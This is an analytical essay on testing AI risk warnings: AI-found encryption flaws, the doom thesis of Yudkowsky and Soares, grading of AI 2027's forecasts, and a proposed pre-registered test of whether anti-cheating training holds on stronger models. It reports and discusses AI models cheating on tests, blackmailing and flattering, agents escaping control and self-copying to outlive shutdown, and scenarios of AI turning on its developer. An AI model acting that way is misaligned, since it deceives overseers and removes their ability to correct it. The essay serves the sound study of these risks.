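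On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, but in another, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the news shook markets and that by the end of the week the companies and officials were trying to calm people down.

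The companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, said in a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026) and by OpenAI, that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The statement doesn't name the affected methods. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish how they found the flaws. They support the government's call for a faster move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and, the companies say, does not share the weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

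Outsiders can check two earlier results, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes in detail. One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic could publish them because neither affected any system in use. They are good evidence that AI can find weaknesses human experts have missed, but they don't show how serious the December weaknesses are.

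The companies' new timetable shows that they take the findings seriously, since a hurried move is expensive. It doesn't show that they are right to do so, just as heavy spending on Y2K didn't show how great that danger was.

If banks, governments and websites all switch in time and no break-ins are discovered, sceptics will argue, as usual, that the danger was never real. The lack of known break-ins would be even weaker evidence than usual here, because anyone who can read encrypted messages has good reason to hide it. Spies can also store messages now and decrypt them later, so the harm might already be under way for secrets that must be kept for a long time.

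The response has risks too, as the attack on HAWK suggests. If another new method proves flawed after everyone has rushed to adopt it, the warning will have done some harm. The cryptographer Matthew Green is more hopeful. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in July, he thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing its new ones now and can learn which of them withstand attack.

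Unlike most heeded warnings, this one could later be clearly confirmed or refuted without the disaster happening, because a mathematical flaw remains after people stop using the method that contains it. Once the important systems have moved to new methods, the companies could publish the attacks, and other cryptographers could try them on the old methods in a laboratory. The companies could also now publish a digital fingerprint of their findings, a short code computed from the full text that reveals nothing about it. Anyone could later check the published text against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the text.

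## What would count for or against the AI risk case

The warning that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe is much broader than the warnings about cheating or encryption. It rests on a chain of claims, some of which people can test long before any disaster. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) presents the argument of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about AI for some twenty years. It lists five claims, ending with the claim that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. The argument that AI is dangerous rests on roughly four claims.

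| Claim | What people can observe short of disaster |
|---|---|
| **AI capability grows rapidly, past human level** | Test scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up AI research |
| **The systems have goals or behaviour nobody wanted** | How often models cheat, deceive or leave their test environments |
| **Developers fail to correct them** | Whether a fix still works on the next, stronger model |
| **The harm is global** | Very little, apart from the damage that escaped agents have done so far |

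Evidence for one claim can give only limited support to the whole case. Suppose someone thinks that, if capability grows rapidly, there is a 20% chance that the other three claims are all true. If they already thought rapid growth was 90% likely, they put the whole case at 18%, and learning that growth is rapid raises it only to 20%. A sceptic who agrees about the other three claims but thought rapid growth was only 20% likely starts at 4% and should also end up at 20%. So evidence of rapid growth should mainly change the minds of people who doubted it.

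### A book with an "if" and a story with two endings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI gave the starkest version of the AI risk case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than humanity collectively", with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers don't write such systems line by line but adjust billions of numbers until the system succeeds at its tasks, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it has. In their view, those goals can differ from what the system was trained for, just as evolution selected people for having children and they ended up craving ice cream.

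This conditional forecast is untested, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Its conditions are also loosely defined. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time it finishes training, and it later starts a plague and takes over the world. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The rest of the story has not happened. That doesn't refute the book, whose threshold is much higher than skill at mathematics, but it shows how easily people could argue afterwards about whether the threshold had been reached.

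Some of the same people also make dated forecasts. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November put the chance of being dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage within a year at "maybe 20%". His forecast covers major wars, so even if it came true, there would probably be survivors who could check it. One year without such a disaster would count only slightly against him. But if he gave the same 20% every year, that would imply a 67% chance of a disaster within five years, and five years without one would begin to count more seriously against his forecasts.

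*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that finds signs in 2027 that its most advanced model is working against it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues anyway, and AI later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, it restricts the model, brings in outside researchers and builds a safer one. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for accuracy, and that 2027 was their single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

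Both endings share the same history up to the decision. Even if that history proves accurate, we can't infer from it which ending would follow, or whether either would.

### How the forecasts in AI 2027 have fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, grades the group's own scenario by pace. If progress that the scenario expected in six months takes twelve, the pace is 50%. The paper put the overall pace at about 65% and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

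That figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the published headline figure is the lower one, averaged by category. One measure, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, scores either 104% or 66%, because the graph originally published contained an error.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some expired predictions, including one for a test score that came in well below the forecast, so the two estimates don't cover the same predictions.

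Outsiders broadly agree. In April *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, although only 14 of those were confirmed, and nine couldn't be tested yet. *Checking in on AI-2027* found the forecast for a test of how well AI can operate a computer one month late and three points short, using a revised version of the test. Todd compared forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Most had expected slower progress than occurred, and *AI 2027* was among the most accurate.

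| Forecast in AI 2027 | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025** | 85% | 74.5% |
| **Score on a test of operating a computer, August 2025** | 65% | 62% in late September |
| **Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025** | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| **Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026** | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
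| **China merges its AI projects, mid-2026** | Yes | No sign of it by August |

The largest surprise came in November, when METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, such a result had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. METR's estimate is rough, since the group would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

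By outcome scoring, *AI 2027* has done well, but almost entirely on the first claim in the chain, which concerns the automation of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks METR's result doesn't settle even that claim. People who expect slow progress usually doubt the next step, from AI that is excellent at AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. An AI that excels at AI research might, for example, lack data from other fields.

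Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds a reason for caution about the endings of *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published an earlier scenario in 2021. The technical forecasts in that scenario held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. The endings of *AI 2027* diverge at a decision by a company and a government, which is the kind of event this type of forecasting has predicted least well.

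### AI as normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, two Princeton computer scientists published a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They intend the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

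They expect the effects to be slow because invention is only the first stage. Companies must then turn a new ability into a product, people must adopt it, and organisations must change how they work. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses the gap between models and useful products. *Lab vs. Life* quotes the two as expecting transformative economic and social effects to take decades. They also think people can keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may do. They would put more effort into making society resilient than into stopping the spread of AI.

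The essay has had some success too. Todd reports that AI had not had large effects on output or employment by October 2026. But most forecasters, including Todd, had expected that, and *AI 2027* doesn't depict a transformed economy by 2026 either, so the lack of large effects is weak evidence for one account over the other. Questions on which the two accounts disagree are more informative.

| | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology | Evidence so far |
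|---|---|---|---|
| **Does AI greatly speed up AI research?** | Yes, and increasingly | Only within limits set by slower steps | Roughly 1.7 times at one company |
| **Do new abilities quickly change the economy?** | Within a few years | Over decades | Fast-growing revenue, little effect on output |
| **Do ordinary safety methods keep working?** | Not if developers race ahead | Yes, if people apply them | Mixed |

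METR's estimate favours *AI 2027* on the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an AI laboratory is the easiest place for AI to spread, because the users build it themselves. That is plausible and testable. If they are right, a hospital or a tax office should gain much less from the same models.

Their view is also hard to refute in the short run. It is a prediction about decades, with no early deadline, and it counts electricity as a normal technology, so even enormous change could fit it. One of their narrower predictions is that AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events, which anyone can check with Brier scores. In a joint statement in November 2025, both teams agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that AI would behave like a normal technology until then. Uneventful years before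 such a system exists therefore favour neither side.

Reassurance about AI can prove itself wrong, just as a warning can, because developers who conclude that AI is a normal technology may drop their checks and make an accident more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to strengthen their defences, which would make an accident less likely. If governments follow that advice, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to show that it made the difference, as anyone whose warning was heeded must.

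### Can anyone test the claim about goals?

The sharpest attack on Yudkowsky and Soares is that nothing could count against them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. (The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and say that critics accuse them of destroying the world.)

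The book's online supplement does offer evidence, including a model that cheated on coding tasks, one that blackmailed people in a test and one that became absurdly flattering. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what we would expect if AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are familiar human failings, and that most chatbots behave well most of the time.

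I don't think either reading gets much from the list.

A model trained to pass tests may well cheat whether it has alien goals or has learned that cheating is rewarded, so its cheating gives little reason to favor one explanation over the other. The list is, however, evidence against the view that it would be easy to make AI behave.

Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only "before" AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that "after" that point the methods have to work on the first try. Kraus, like Barnett and colleagues, asks why the line should be so sharp, when AI will presumably pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers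 that gradual progress doesn't help, because developers eventually have to rely on methods they could test only where "you can observe your failures and learn from them".

The commenter is right about the logic. How worrying this is depends on how well safety methods carry over to stronger systems. Developers can test that on smaller jumps in capability by applying methods tuned on one model, unchanged, to a much stronger one and recording whether they work the first time. Repeated failures on the first attempt would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If the methods kept working, Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue that the last jump is different in kind, but Lakatos would then expect them to name an earlier sign of the difference that others could look for.

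In a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. That is good evidence of unwanted behaviour, and the two-month gap is some evidence that correction was slow. But someone who expects correction to work would have correctly predicted that the incident wouldn't become a catastrophe.

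### Who could claim to have been heeded

Response effectiveness, *e*, is specific to each action. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the challenge "is not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill", which implies that *e* is near zero for today's safety work. They want an international treaty to stop the research, so they must think *e* is high for that action.

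Suppose that companies build a superintelligence with present methods and nobody dies. Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't defend their warning by saying that the thousands of people working on safety had prevented the disaster, because they had said that this work was close to useless.

Rearranging the Bayesian formula shows how much credit a warner must have given the work in advance. With *L* for the likelihood ratio and *q*, as before, for the chance of disaster if nobody acts,

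*e* = 1 − (1 − *L*) / *q*

If a warner was 90% sure that the hazard was real and put *q* at 0.95, how sure she may remain after a quiet outcome depends on the *e* she stated beforehand.

| Belief she may keep | *e* she must have stated |
|---|---|
| 31% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.42 |
| 85% | 0.61 |

If she said the work was useless, she has to lower her confidence from 90% to 31%. To stay at 80%, she must have said that the work removed about two-fifths of the danger. She may later raise *e*, her estimate of that share, if someone finds independent evidence, such as that safety training had removed a hostile goal from a model. But that would mean she was wrong to call the work useless, and her case for stopping all research was weaker than she thought.

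A warner who did credit safety work can claim to have been heeded, but owes evidence that the work had an effect.

| What happens | A warner who said only a halt would work | A warner who credited safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments halt development in time** | Was heeded, but the forecast is untested | Can't say whether the halt was needed |
| **Superintelligence arrives by present methods, without disaster** | Was wrong about the danger or about the work | May have been heeded, and owes evidence |
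| **It arrives after a breakthrough in safety, without disaster** | Forecast untested, if the breakthrough meets a standard set beforehand | May have been heeded, and owes evidence |

There is no row for disaster because, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would be left to record one. Outcomes can therefore only count against their thesis, which is unfair to them if it is true. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that survival is still evidence, although some people say it is not, since survivors could not have observed anything else. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers still argue about the example. People can avoid most of the argument by writing down their probabilities beforehand, when both outcomes are possible.

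### What carries over from Y2K, ozone and pandemics

The most convincing evidence about Y2K came from comparing users of the same product with and without the repair. We can similarly compare AI developers with stronger and weaker safeguards for local harms such as deleted files and stolen data, provided their models are about equally capable and do similar work. This comparison doesn't work for a harm that reaches everyone, because if a careless company's AI started a global plague, the careful company's customers would catch it too. And if the careless company has had no catastrophe so far, that is evidence about today's models but rather weak evidence about stronger ones.

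Scientists confirmed the mechanism of ozone loss by finding chlorine monoxide at levels that rival explanations did not predict. Cheating by AI models is a weaker test, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect some of it. A closer match would be finding the same hidden aim active inside a model across many unrelated tasks, then showing that removing it changed the model's behaviour. Even that would be little help in estimating the scale of the harm. Chemists were right that chlorine destroys ozone long before they could agree on how much ozone would be lost.

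The pandemic forecasts went wrong partly because modellers left out how frightened people change their behaviour without being told to. Kraus finds a similar omission in the story of Sable, where a plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. In reality, job losses, scams and escaped agents would probably alarm people well before a superintelligence existed, whether or not they had read the book. As with Covid-19, that limits how much of the response can be credited to the warning. But people stayed at home in 2020 because they could see that others were dying. They would have much less to react to if an AI hid its intentions or moved very fast.

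### A record that both sides could sign

Several people already grade AI forecasts in public. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict. The State of AI Report (2026) lists dated forecasts, for example that within a year a deployed agent will copy itself elsewhere and keep running after its original is shut down. It graded two of its ten 2025 forecasts as hits, three as misses and five as "partial". The thresholds were probably too vague, since half the results were "partial".

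Forecasters also need to state their conditions clearly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they had not been clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had assumed something different from what their published notes implied. Their forecasts now apply only if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Forecasters need to specify the event they are predicting, too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes, among other events, when AI gains a given ability, when people can no longer change course, when AI is visibly in charge and when everyone is dead.

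Here is an invented entry on the claim about correction, which divides the two sides most and which they can test without a disaster.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Training that stops one model from cheating fails on a much stronger model |
| **Condition** | A developer builds a model that completes tasks four times as long as its 2026 model could, and trains one copy with its 2026 anti-cheating method, unchanged |
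| **Date** | Results by 31 December 2027 |
| **Threshold** | The unchanged copy cheats at least twice as often as the 2026 model, on private tasks that an outside body has chosen |
| **What counts as heeding** | Before the test, the developer records that it changed the training of its released model because of this warning |
| **Expected effect** | The released model cheats at most half as often as the unchanged copy |
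| **Lowers the proponent's belief** | The unchanged copy stays below the threshold |
| **Lowers the critic's belief** | It reaches the threshold |

The unchanged copy is the comparison group, and the developer should keep it well isolated. If the 2026 model cheats in 4% of runs, 1,000 runs of each model would be enough to detect a rise to 8%, as long as the runs cover many tasks. The outside body should disguise the tasks as real work so that the models don't recognise them as tests.

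Both sides then have to agree on how likely the result is under each view. Suppose they agree on an 80% chance of reaching the threshold if corrections tend to fail on stronger models, and a 25% chance if corrections tend to last. The proponent starts out 70% confident that corrections tend to fail, and the critic 20%.

| | Proponent | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the test** | 70% | 20% |
| **If the copy reaches the threshold** | 88% | 44% |
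| **If it does not** | 38% | 6% |

They would still disagree after either result, though one of them would have changed their view a lot. The entry covers only one step in the argument, so neither result would be much evidence about whether a failure of correction could kill everyone. If the developer never tests an unchanged copy, the entry is void, and the proponent can't cite the released model's good behaviour as proof that the warning worked.
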